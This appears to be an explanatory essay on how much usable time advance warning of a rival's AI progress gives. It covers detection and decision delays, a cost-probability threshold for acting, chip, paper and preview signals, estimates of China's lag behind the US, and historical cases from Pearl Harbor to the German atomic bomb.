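# What advance warning of a rival's AI progress buys: lead time, response time and the conditions under which it helps

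## What is lead time, and how does a warning become usable time?

In the competition to build artificial intelligence (AI), a *warning* is a judgement that a rival's advance is coming or has happened, delivered to someone who can act on it. The idea comes from military intelligence, whose analysts have worked since the Second World War to warn governments of surprise attacks. A government or company that learns early of a rival's AI breakthrough may have time to catch up, strengthen its defences, negotiate, or finish testing its own systems. It is hard to say how much time it has, because someone must first believe the warning and choose a response, and many responses take months to carry out.

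The rivals are states and companies. The United States and China compete for leadership in AI, and so do the firms that train the most capable ("frontier") models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. These contests overlap because a government's position depends largely on what its companies can do. Anthropic, which has a stake in the matter, says the democracies are substantially ahead in computing power, partly because of American export controls.

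A *capability jump* is a rise in what a rival's systems can do that is larger, or comes sooner, than outsiders expected. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an AI race that begins with such a jump, when a system automates machine learning engineering and each model then helps to build the next. A Hoover Institution paper lists the acquisition and unveiling of new weapons or capabilities among the classic forms of strategic surprise, alongside the unexpected attack.

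Information about a rival's capabilities, pace or safeguards is *safety-relevant intelligence* when it bears on how fast or how carefully one's own side should proceed. Examples include reports that a rival has doubled its training budget or has stopped testing its models for dangerous behaviour. A company can use such intelligence for *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. It can slow down more if it knows it is a year ahead than if it only hopes it is.

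### Leads and the time they give

Being ahead, knowing it and having time to respond are different things. Other things being equal, a longer lead gives more time, which is why IFP, an American think tank, recommends extending the United States' AI lead. But a laboratory that is ahead without knowing it can hurry for no reason, and one that knows its lead to the week can still have no response it could complete in that time.

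The usual measure of a lead is the *calendar lag*, or raw lead, which is how long ago the leader reached the capability that the follower has now. If a follower matches in October what the leader could do in April, the lag is six months. *Catch-up time*, which can be quite different, is how long the leader could halt and still be ahead. In Gan's main example, the follower trails by six months but needs twelve to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

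The gap between those figures is due to *diffusion*, the progress a follower makes from the leader's published, copied or stolen work rather than from its own research. If the leader halts, a follower that learns mostly from it has less left to learn as it catches up, so its progress slows towards the pace of its own research. Gan turns this into a formula for catch-up time. In the example, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the outset. Gan calculated that figure, rather than measuring it, by taking the lag and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and working out how much diffusion would reconcile them.

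AI advances do diffuse to competitors. Lawfare, which covers national security law, recalls that Google developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. A leader that speeds up can in this way speed up its competitors too.

The same visible gap can also give different amounts of time at different dates. Suppose both sides pause development while their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that secretly breaks the pause after two years has far more computing power than it had at the start, and in Gan's example it closes the unchanged gap in under six months instead of twelve.

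How much a few months matter depends on *decisiveness*, which is how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning a race. A rival's one-month lead is an emergency if decisiveness is high, but only a nuisance if it is low. According to RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, these situations are hard to tell apart while they are happening, so a government may overreact to a lead that will soon disappear or overlook the conditions under which an early advantage becomes permanent.

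### From the first signal to a response

Suppose a rival places an unusual order of chips on day 0, the first signal of a new capability that it has in use by day 300. Analysts need 60 days to notice the signal, check it and form a judgement. Their superior, who can act on the warning, needs another 75 days to believe them and decide what to do.

| Day | Event | Time left before day 300 |
|---|---|---|
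| 0 | The first signal exists | 300 days |
| 60 | The warning reaches the decision-maker | 240 days (lead time) |
| 135 | The decision-maker chooses a response | 165 days (usable response time) |
| 255 | A response that needs 120 days takes effect | 45 days to spare |
| 300 | The rival's capability is in use | none |
| 335 | A response that needs 200 days takes effect | 35 days too late |

*Lead time* is the interval between a warning reaching a decision-maker and the rival's capability taking effect, which is 240 days in this example. *Usable response time* is what remains of the lead time once the decision-maker has believed the warning and decided what to do, here 165 days. The *implementation delay* is the time between that decision and the response taking effect. A response with an implementation delay of 120 days succeeds, but one with a delay of 200 days comes too late to help, despite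 the eight months' notice.

The first interval is *detection delay*, the time between a rival's advance and a credible finding that it has happened. In the example, it is 60 days if the signal appeared as soon as the advance began. If the rival had already worked unseen for three months, the detection delay is five months, and even perfectly efficient analysts could not have shortened the first three.

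Working backwards from day 300 is often more useful. Gan does this with the *response window*, the period in which the leader can still respond to a finding in time, which equals catch-up time minus implementation delay. If the 300 days are the catch-up time of a follower that starts moving while the leader stands still, and the leader needs 120 days to get going again, the window is 180 days. A finding on day 170 is then still useful if the leader decides at once. If the leader needs 200 days, the window shrinks to 100. Assessment takes 60 of those, which leaves 40 for belief and decision, but the decision-maker in the example took 75.

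A day saved at one stage helps as much as a day saved at any other. Halving the 60 days of assessment through better collection would still leave the slow response five days late, but reaching a decision in 40 days would make it on time without any improvement in intelligence. American arms control officials also separated these stages during the Cold War. Gan recounts that a 1989 government assessment of how to verify the START treaty on nuclear arms distinguished between collecting information, judging how much a violation would matter, and having countermeasures ready in time.

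Defence planners sometimes base whole strategies on such intervals. According to The Forge, an Australian defence journal, the Australian government has warned that it "no longer has the luxury of a ten-year window of strategic warning time". By the same arithmetic as in the table, a country can put off ordering a ship that takes eight years to build if it has ten years' notice, but not if it has five.

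AI fits the timeline less neatly than a ship or an invasion does, because an AI capability seldom takes effect on a single day. A laboratory tests a model internally, gives it to a few customers, finds new uses for it and improves it. Day 300 therefore depends on which of these moments one counts. A company worried about losing customers and a government worried about attacks on its networks could pick different dates for the same model, and so have different lead times from the same warning.

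The deadline can also be soft, since a response that arrives 35 days late may still limit the damage. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that analysts should grade the success of warnings on a spectrum rather than as hits or misses.

### When a warning is worth acting on

Having time to respond does not make responding wise. The warning may be false, and the response has a price. Suppose the warning is true with probability *p*, and that the rival's advance would cause a loss *L* if nobody responded. A timely response averts a share *r* of that loss and costs *C*, which the responder pays whether or not the warning turns out to be true. On average the response saves *p* × *r* × *L*. It is worth making when that exceeds *C*, or, rearranged, when

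*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

Suppose *C* is $2 billion, *L* is $20 billion and *r* is 0.4. A timely response to a true warning averts a loss of $8 billion, so the threshold is 2/8, or 0.25. A decision-maker should respond if they think the warning has a 30 percent chance of being true, but not if they think the chance is 20 percent.

A warning with a 30 percent chance of being true is still more likely to be false. Someone who follows the rule and faces a run of warnings right at the threshold will respond to a false alarm three times out of four. Those responses will look like mistakes afterwards, even though each was the right decision at the time.

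The rule also gives the value of further information, which helps only if it could change the decision. A new report that raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.6 has no value here, because the decision-maker was going to respond anyway. A report that raises it from 0.05 to 0.15 has no value either, because she still wouldn't respond. At a probability of 0.2 she would do nothing, but certainty would let her respond in the one case in five where responding helps, for a net saving of 6 each time. Certainty is therefore worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. Its value is highest at the threshold, where the same calculation gives 1.5. At a probability of 0.9 she would already respond, so certainty is worth only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, from avoiding a wasted response in one case in ten.

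All of this assumes a response that works. If the implementation delay is longer than the usable response time, *r* falls to zero or close to it, and intelligence about the rival has no value for that decision. Preparation keeps *r* up. Davis (2003), in *Strategic Warning*, a paper for the Central Intelligence Agency's school of analysis, makes the related point that foreknowledge tends to reduce damage but cannot always do so without preparedness.

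Waiting for better evidence can change both *p* and *r*. In the timeline above, the 120-day response had 45 days of slack on day 135, so the decision-maker could have spent those days gathering evidence without weakening the response. After day 180, each further day of study reduces what the response can achieve and raises the probability needed to justify acting. If *r* drops from 0.4 to 0.2, that probability doubles to 0.5, and at *r* = 0.1 even certainty would not justify acting.

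*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) presents a formal model of a closely related choice, in which an analyst must decide whether to alert her principal now or wait until she knows more, depending partly on how fast she thinks the crisis is moving. Blum and Paté-Cornell applied the model to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. They found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried a good deal of information, which American analysts misread. They also found that the probabilities of the various possible attacks were fairly low, but the consequences were grave enough that this kind of reasoning would have been useful to those in charge. Similarly, in the threshold formula, raising *L* from 20 to 200 with everything else unchanged lowers the required probability to 2.5 percent.

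Cheap, reversible steps can start on much weaker evidence than expensive ones. A step that costs 0.1 and averts a twentieth of a loss of 20 is worth taking at any probability above 0.1. Such steps may help more by shortening the response that follows. Suppose the first 80 days of the slow, 200-day response consist of drafting orders, reserving computing capacity and lining up staff, all of which the decision-maker can cancel. If that work begins when the warning arrives on day 60, only 125 days of work remain at the decision on day 135. The response then takes effect on day 260, with 40 days to spare, when it would otherwise have been 35 days late.

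In warning intelligence, analysts have traditionally divided warnings into ambiguous and unambiguous ones. Copple (2024) argues in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that this division gives policymakers a false sense of security, because it suggests that a clear signal will come before they need to act. Copple's cases are Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War of 1973.

All four quantities are hard to estimate for AI. Nobody has a long record of capability jumps from which to estimate *p*. The cost *C* should include the safety work that a company skips when it hurries, which may be its largest component. The formula is useful for identifying what people disagree about. Two officials who argue over whether a rumour about a rival is true may agree on *p* but disagree about whether the proposed response would achieve anything.

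### Why warnings go unused

The timeline shows the 75 days between warning and decision as a simple delay. The literature on surprise attack, which is mostly about cases where no decision came, suggests that much of the difficulty in using a warning arises between those two points.

Roberta Wohlstetter gave that literature its vocabulary of signals and noise. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), she asked how the attack could surprise a country that was reading top-secret Japanese codes and could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves. She concluded that signals of the attack were present but buried in noise, the mass of incomplete and conflicting material. Some intelligence pointed to Pearl Harbor, and some to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had lowered America's guard, as History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts. American planners also found it hard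 to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

On this account, much of the time is spent on assessment, before anyone has a warning to deliver, and each false alarm makes the next warning harder to believe. The threshold formula doesn't include this additional harm. A decision-maker who responds at 25 percent, the threshold given by the formula, will produce many false alarms.

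Richard Betts, a political scientist, argues that the main failure comes later, among the people who receive the warning. His best-known example in *Surprise Attack* (1982) is Stalin, who had abundant evidence of German designs on the Soviet Union in 1941. Stalin held back from defensive measures that Germany might find "provocative" because he believed restraint would avert the attack. Germany invaded that June. More intelligence of the same kind would hardly have helped, because Stalin's mistake was about how his own response would affect Germany. The threshold formula leaves out any such effect, since it treats *p* as a fact about the rival that the response doesn't change.

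Betts had already argued in a 1978 article that the major failures of warning owe more to the psychology of leaders than to analysts missing relevant data. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He also held that analysis and decision interact rather than occurring in sequence, which is a fair objection to any tidy timeline. A doubtful leader asks for more analysis, and what analysts think the leader will accept affects what they write, so the 60 days and the 75 days may overlap or repeat.

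Betts was pessimistic about remedies. Appointing a devil's advocate or always planning for the worst case either takes time that leaders do not have or solves one problem but creates another. Worst-case planning, for example, would produce more of the kind of false alarms that dulled American attention before Pearl Harbor.

Cynthia Grabo worked in American intelligence from 1942 to 1980, mostly on warning, and wrote a classified textbook on the subject in the early 1970s. The later public edition, *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), calls warning "an intangible, an abstraction, a theory, a deduction, a perception, a belief". She meant that a warning is a judgement about what other people will probably decide to do, and that no one can prove it to an official until it is too late to matter.

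Grabo concluded from this that a warning does not exist until it has reached the policymaker and he knows that he has been warned. An ominous phrase deep in a long report does not count, because a busy official may read only the first paragraph. Saying that an adversary *can* attack "if he chooses" may even reassure the reader, by implying that the adversary has yet to choose. Adding more people to the discussion tends to weaken the judgement for the sake of agreement. In her experience, a minority of analysts, scattered across the agencies, had most often been right in a crisis.

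Grabo's main example is the Chinese intervention in the Korean War. On 3 October 1950 Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador that China would enter the war if American and United Nations forces crossed the 38th parallel. Those forces first detected Chinese troops in Korea on about 26 October. By 15 November an interagency committee in Washington had reached a judgement that Grabo calls a substantial warning, though less clear and loud than it might have been. The main Chinese offensive began on 26 November.

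The offensive came a month after the first contact and about ten days after the committee's judgement. Ten days is short, but the most useful responses were quick: halting the advance towards the Chinese border, and preparing defences in case the committee was right. No such orders went out, and in Grabo's view intelligence that leads to no action is in vain, however brilliant it is.

That standard is too harsh for judging decision-makers. If the threshold for acting is a 25 percent chance that a warning is true, an official who declines to act on a warning with a 10 percent chance has decided correctly, even if the attack comes. Responsible Statecraft (2020) gives the example of an official who hesitates to order a hurricane evacuation, which can prove unnecessary if the storm shifts slightly. The official faces a real trade-off, as did the state governors who agonised over shutting down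 their economies at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Officials may also hesitate for worse reasons, which can be hard to tell from the good ones. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, an official who acts on a warning that proves false faces visible, personal consequences, while one who ignores a true warning shares the blame with colleagues, predecessors and the institution. Such an official will demand a higher probability than *C* / (*rL*) calls for, because he counts the harm to his own career as part of *C* and bears only a small part of *L*.

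The historical record also overrepresents failures of warning. Historians study Pearl Harbor because the attack came. When a warning leads a government to mobilise, and the attacker loses surprise and calls off the attack, the analysts who gave the warning appear to have been wrong. Nobody knows how many such cases there are. A count of famous surprises therefore makes warning look less useful than it is, and a leader who judges the next alarm by how often past ones came true will trust it too little.

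## How early can a rival's AI progress be seen?

Before a company trains a frontier model, it needs chips, a data centre with enough electricity, and people who know how to use them. It often publishes some of its methods, then shows the model to the public and later releases it. Outsiders can watch each step. The early steps give them the most warning but the least information about what the model will be able to do.

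| Signal | What outsiders can learn from it | Rough notice before release |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and data-centre construction | How much computing power the rival will have | A year or more |
| Hiring | Which problems the rival is working on | Several months to a year |
| Papers | Which methods already work | A month to a year |
| Previews | What the developer claims the model can do | Days to four months |
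| Tests of the released model | What the model can do when others test it | None |

The hiring figure is a guess. The others are based on a few cases, mostly involving DeepSeek and OpenAI, and another company could easily give more or less notice.

### Chips, people, papers and previews

DeepSeek's chip purchases show how early the first signal of a rival's progress can come. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, having trained it on H800s, which Nvidia designed to stay within the American export limits of 2022. Washington extended the limits to cover the H800 in October 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that the chips had presumably reached China before then. If so, they were bought at least 14 months before V3's release.

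A chip purchase is a poor guide to how good the model will be, though. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, and that xAI, Elon Musk's company, used 3.5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 3, almost ninety times as many. Yet R1 scored 139.3 and Grok 3 scored 138.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. R1 is a *reasoning model*, meaning that DeepSeek trained it to work through a problem at length before answering. This change of method probably explains much of the result, and nobody could have inferred it from shipping records.

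Even counting the chips is difficult. *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports that Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, puts China's chip production at about 4 percent of Nvidia's but thinks smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 percent. By his estimates, an analyst who counted only chips made in China would understate its share by about a factor of ten.

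Chip orders should become easier to detect as they grow. Amodei put DeepSeek's stock at about 50,000 chips, relying on estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek has not confirmed. He expects some smuggling on that scale. A million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars, and an order of that size is much harder to hide.

Hiring gives a better idea of a laboratory's direction. If it recruits a dozen specialists in chip design, its rivals can guess what it is planning, and they may first hear of the hiring from their own departing staff. A new team usually needs months to produce anything, so the warning can come months ahead. But companies also hire for projects they later drop, and a job advertisement is no evidence that the work is going well.

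A rival's published paper is evidence that something worked. In February 2024 DeepSeek's researchers published the reinforcement learning method, a way of rewarding a model for good answers, that they would use to train R1 eleven months later. Laboratories published many training methods that year, and readers had no particular reason to single out this one. In Wohlstetter's terms, it was a signal surrounded by noise. Companies also choose what to publish, so a laboratory that stops publishing may have run out of ideas or may be keeping a valuable one secret.

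A preview is usually the first signal about a particular model. According to Epoch, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. During those 117 days, rivals knew what OpenAI claimed about o3 but could not test it themselves.

The notice can be much shorter. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, on 27 July. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, so defenders worried about that had eleven days to prepare.

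### What a release reveals

Outsiders can test a model quickly once it is public. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), do much of this testing. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) one week after Moonshot released the model. That is a short detection delay counted from the release, but Moonshot's customers were already using Kimi K3, so the assessment gave no lead time on the model itself.

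A rival's past lag can help predict when it will match a new model. Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so a forecast based on the average would have put a Chinese equivalent in March 2026. DeepSeek previewed V4 about a month later than that, in April, and CAISI (2026) judged that its strongest version, V4 Pro, performed about as well as GPT-5.

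A government could have made that forecast at the end of 2025 using only public release dates, which would have given it a useful warning of more than three months. However, the match is rougher than it looks because Epoch and CAISI use different tests. The forecast also relies on the average gap. Adding the minimum and maximum gaps to GPT-5's release date instead gives a range of December 2025 to October 2026 for the Chinese equivalent.

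All of this concerns released models. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. OpenAI had some version of o3 for at least four months before the public could use it. If a rival trains a model that can do much of its machine learning engineering, the kind of jump that begins Gan's race, it benefits from the first day, but outside tests will not detect the change until it releases that model or a successor. If it waits six months, the delay in detection alone uses up a six-month lead.

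For now, this blind spot is probably smaller for outsiders watching China than for those watching the United States, because leading Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. They may not keep doing so. Amodei told ChinaTalk that companies that start with open weights often stop when they need to make a profit.

### How far behind is China?

Most of the published estimates are calendar lags of Chinese or open-weight models behind the leading American ones.

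CAISI's method comes from educational testing. CAISI treats AI models as students and the tasks in its *benchmarks*, or standard sets of test problems, as exam questions. A model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so it has an even chance at a task that matches its capability. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI fitted these capabilities and difficulties to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It could then ask which American model was about as capable as V4 Pro and how long ago that model had come out.

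Epoch makes a similar comparison with its own index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. It uses 70 short cybersecurity problems and a smaller set of simulated networks that the model must attack. Sullivan gave his figure at a Harvard forum. According to the Crimson, he credited the lead largely to chips and did not explain how he had measured it. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), an analysis for the technology site Tom's Hardware, gives the highest recent number, which is a projection of how far Chinese models could fall behind because of export controls and other pressures.

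| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models, general index | 7 months on average since 2023 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, general index | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five domains | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
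| Sullivan, in The Harvard Crimson | October 2026 | China and the United States at the frontier, no method given | About 6 months |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Chinese models and their competitors, a projection | Up to 9 months |

These sources disagree partly because they measure different gaps. AISI and the second Epoch figure compare open models with closed ones, regardless of country. The leading open models that AISI tested were Chinese, so in practice this comparison overlaps with one between China and the United States. But if a Chinese company kept its best model closed, China could catch up with the United States while the gap between open and closed models stayed the same.

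How far behind a rival appears depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier on the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, but it was eight months behind on CAISI's tests. It scored 97 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model must rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

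CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which is a good reason to trust its figure more than DeepSeek's. Developers can also prepare for public tests, and according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. The resulting scores are real but may overstate how well the models do on other tasks.

The gap between a rival's models and one's own may depend on which abilities are tested. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluates a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI matched its overall performance to an American model from six months earlier, but its cyber performance to one from four months earlier. AISI also found a four-month gap on its short cyber problems, but a gap of almost seven months on its simulated networks, where a model has to sustain a long attack. AISI treats the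 network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than problems.

Verdicts on Kimi K3 varied even more. Axios announced the end of the American lead after the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that it was well behind in cyberattack. It took full control of the target in none of 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. Assessments can also go out of date quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, behind newer American models.

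Reports also confuse gaps in score with gaps in time. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent on 5 October 2026, the same day Sullivan spoke of a six-month gap. The 3 percent figure comes from LiveBench, a benchmark on which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model 83.4. It doesn't contradict Sullivan's figure, because scores bunch together as the best models approach the top of a test, and a difference of two points could then represent a few weeks of work or most of a year.

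Estimates of a rival's lag also depend on the date they count from, and most use release dates because those are public. If a Chinese company matched o3 tomorrow, its lag would be almost four months longer counted from OpenAI's announcement than from the release. It would be longer still if counted from the end of training, but outsiders seldom know that date. OpenAI may have kept improving o3 between the announcement and the release, so neither of those dates is clearly the right one. A government worried about secret progress would prefer to know the gap between finished models, since the gap between releases measures only what customers can buy.

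These estimates are imprecise. Epoch finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, so three months of progress is about 3.5 points. Epoch's uncertainty range for one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, runs from 141.0 to 147.2, which is more than five months of progress. Some of this error cancels when comparing two models that took the same tests, but probably not all of it.

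Converting points into months is also a problem. Epoch's average gap between open and closed models in 2026 is four months, which corresponds to 8 points, but at 14 points a year, an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months. Both figures can be right if the closed models improved unusually fast during that period.

If an estimate of a six-month gap is off by up to three months either way, the real gap could be anywhere from three to nine months. Suppose that a leader needs four months to carry out its response and, for simplicity, that the rival's catch-up time equals the gap. The response window is then five months if the gap is nine months, and two months if it is six. If the gap is three months, the response will come too late even if the leader learns of the rival's move at once and decides the same day. The published estimates are not precise enough for a government to know which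 of these positions it is in.

### DeepSeek, from preview to policy

The release of R1 is the best-known surprise in the AI competition so far, although DeepSeek had already shown most of what was coming.

On 20 November 2024, DeepSeek put a preview of its reasoning model online for anyone to try. In late December it released V3 with a long technical report. R1 followed on 20 January 2025, 61 days after the preview. As Amodei explained to ChinaTalk, R1 was a second stage of training on top of V3, so someone who had tried the preview and read the report knew about both of its main ingredients nearly a month before its release. Investors reacted only on 27 January, a week after the release, when Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent and it lost almost $600 billion in market value.

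Collecting the information took very little of this time, because everything up to R1 itself was on DeepSeek's website or in its papers. Most of the delay arose because people either didn't believe the reports or hadn't read them.

Amodei's account supports this. He told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had long followed DeepSeek and had for more than a year considered it probably China's strongest AI developer. He thought the people who were shocked had missed many of the earlier steps and then overreacted. He argued that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had been falling roughly fourfold each year, and that R1 was on that trend. An observer who knew the trend could have expected a cheap model of about this quality at about this time, although it was new for a Chinese company to be the one to produce it.

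Amodei said this after R1's release, and he had reason to make the model look unsurprising, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he was arguing for tighter export controls. He did not claim that Anthropic had predicted when R1 would come out or how good it would be. His statement is decent evidence that a well-informed company could identify the right rival a year early. It is weaker evidence that the knowledge changed what Anthropic did, because he said only that it had informed the company's view of how things would evolve.

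The government's delay, by contrast, came from deciding on a response and carrying it out, since it was clear in Washington by February 2025 that DeepSeek mattered. In April the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell customers in China the H20, a chip better suited to running models than to training them. Amodei had called for a ban on the H20 after R1 appeared, but it is hard to know how much R1 influenced the decision. In July the government allowed sales to resume.

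The same month, the Trump administration directed CAISI in its AI Action Plan to evaluate frontier models from China. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, published the first such evaluation, of DeepSeek's models, at the end of September, eight months after R1. CAISI's later work was much faster. It evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, in November 2025, the month it was released, and took only a week to produce its first results on Kimi K3. By then it already had its instructions and tests.

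Believing the preview in November 2024 would not have stopped R1. DeepSeek already had its chips, so an export control imposed then would have had little effect in the two months before R1's release. The only signal early enough for that response was DeepSeek's purchase of the H800s in 2023 or before, when it was one of many Chinese companies buying chips and few people outside the industry had heard of it. Believing the preview could still have made the reaction to R1 calmer, and perhaps let testing and the decisions about the H20 start a few months earlier.

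### What American intelligence has said in public

The US intelligence agencies publish their view of China's AI in the Annual Threat Assessment, most recently on 18 March 2026. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) presents the assessment as the view of the whole intelligence community. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies call AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor" to the United States. They write that China is spreading the use of AI at scale, at home and abroad, using its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships.

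AI has become more prominent in these assessments. In 2024 the agencies wrote mainly about how it might help with weapons research, propaganda and surveillance. In 2025 they described a Chinese national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, sees a structural shift in the 2026 edition towards treating AI, quantum computing and advanced semiconductors as the main components of national power. In September 2026 the FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models.

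Defense One's account of the assessment gives no estimate of the gap in months. China could be the most capable competitor whether the gap is three months or twelve, so that description is little help to an official who must decide how fast to move. The classified versions may be more precise. The assessment is also published only once a year, and keeping up with a six-month gap would require one every six months. Moonshot released Kimi K3 four months after the 2026 edition. Officials receive classified briefings far more often than once a year, but Congress and the companies rely more on public information.

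Intelligence agencies do not disclose what they cannot detect, so outsiders have to infer it from the kinds of evidence agencies collect. A satellite can photograph a data centre, and an intercepted message can reveal an order of smuggled chips, but neither shows what a model trained on those chips can do. Until the model is released, that information is in the developer's test results, and an agency needs an informant or access to the company's computers to read them.

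Even a well-placed informant may be unable to say what a new model can do or how the rival will use it. Developers often discover a model's abilities only after they have trained it, and in the first weeks after a jump in capability they may not know how large it was. Their managers may not yet have decided whether to release the model or keep it for their own research. Grabo describes a warning as a judgement about what other people will probably decide, and that applies to this choice too.

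## What did early knowledge of a rival buy in the nuclear and missile races?

Between 1942 and 1972, American officials had to judge a rival's progress on a new strategic weapon four times. Historians can now compare many of their secret estimates with what the rival was doing, which nobody can yet do for AI. The officials overestimated the German bomb and the Soviet missile force. They expected the Soviet bomb years later than it came, and they prepared for a far larger missile defence than the Soviets built.

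### The German bomb, 1942–1945

In August 1939, in a letter that the physicist Leo Szilard helped him draft, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb drove the early American work and peaked in mid-1942. That June Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs were due. Restricted Data, a blog on nuclear history, notes that Compton had seen no intelligence on the German work. He assumed that German physicists were as clever and well informed as his own, and this assumption helped his case for speeding up the American project.

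German physicists knew roughly what the Americans knew. But while the United States was moving from research to production, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare during the war, and that nobody else was likely to build one either. They kept a modest programme of reactor research.

The Allies revised their view of the German bomb project in stages. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy at a German scientific publisher, had concluded that the German work was going nowhere. British officers could follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, more easily than they would have expected if he were running a crash programme, and they saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, wrote in January 1944 that he agreed a German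 bomb was unlikely. But he would not treat the matter as closed while reports that Germany had enough uranium remained unexplained. His caution was reasonable, because failing to find a bomb project is weaker evidence than confirming that none exists.

Groves had meanwhile set up the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies and searched laboratories. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence, describes how the team entered Strasbourg on 25 November 1944 and found German physicists hiding in a hospital, dressed as medical staff. The physicists revealed nothing, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, arrived on 3 December and learned from their letters and other captured papers that in August the Germans had only recently begun to experiment with a reactor. They had not separated any useful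 amount of uranium-235, the form needed for a bomb. Goudsmit thought they were about where the Americans had been in 1940. He reached this conclusion almost two and a half years after the Germans gave up the race and nearly eight months before the first American test.

General Eisenhower could use the finding as soon as he was told of it. His chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, asked Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, whether the army should accept heavier casualties to speed up its attack on Germany and end the war before a German atomic bomb was ready. Bush answered that Eisenhower "could take a couple more years, if necessary". The story comes from Bush's memoir, but if he remembered it correctly, his answer removed a reason to accept those extra casualties.

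The physicists designing the bomb at Los Alamos did not slow down. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, testified in 1954 that they had never worked harder than in the period after Germany surrendered. By then the bomb had other purposes. Bush had told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany. The plants in Tennessee and Washington State were running or nearly finished, so stopping would have recovered little of the money. Alsos does not seem to have fully convinced Groves until the following spring, when its teams had seized the German scientists and materials.

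Even Alsos kept growing, although Groves's chief intelligence officer had expected to close it once the German question was settled, and Goudsmit had hinted to his wife that he might be home around Christmas. In January 1945 the army gave Alsos more staff and equipment of its own. Its new task was to keep German uranium and scientists out of Soviet hands. That March, 612 American bombers attacked a uranium plant at Oranienburg, near Berlin, because it lay in the future Soviet zone and Alsos could not reach it before the Soviets.

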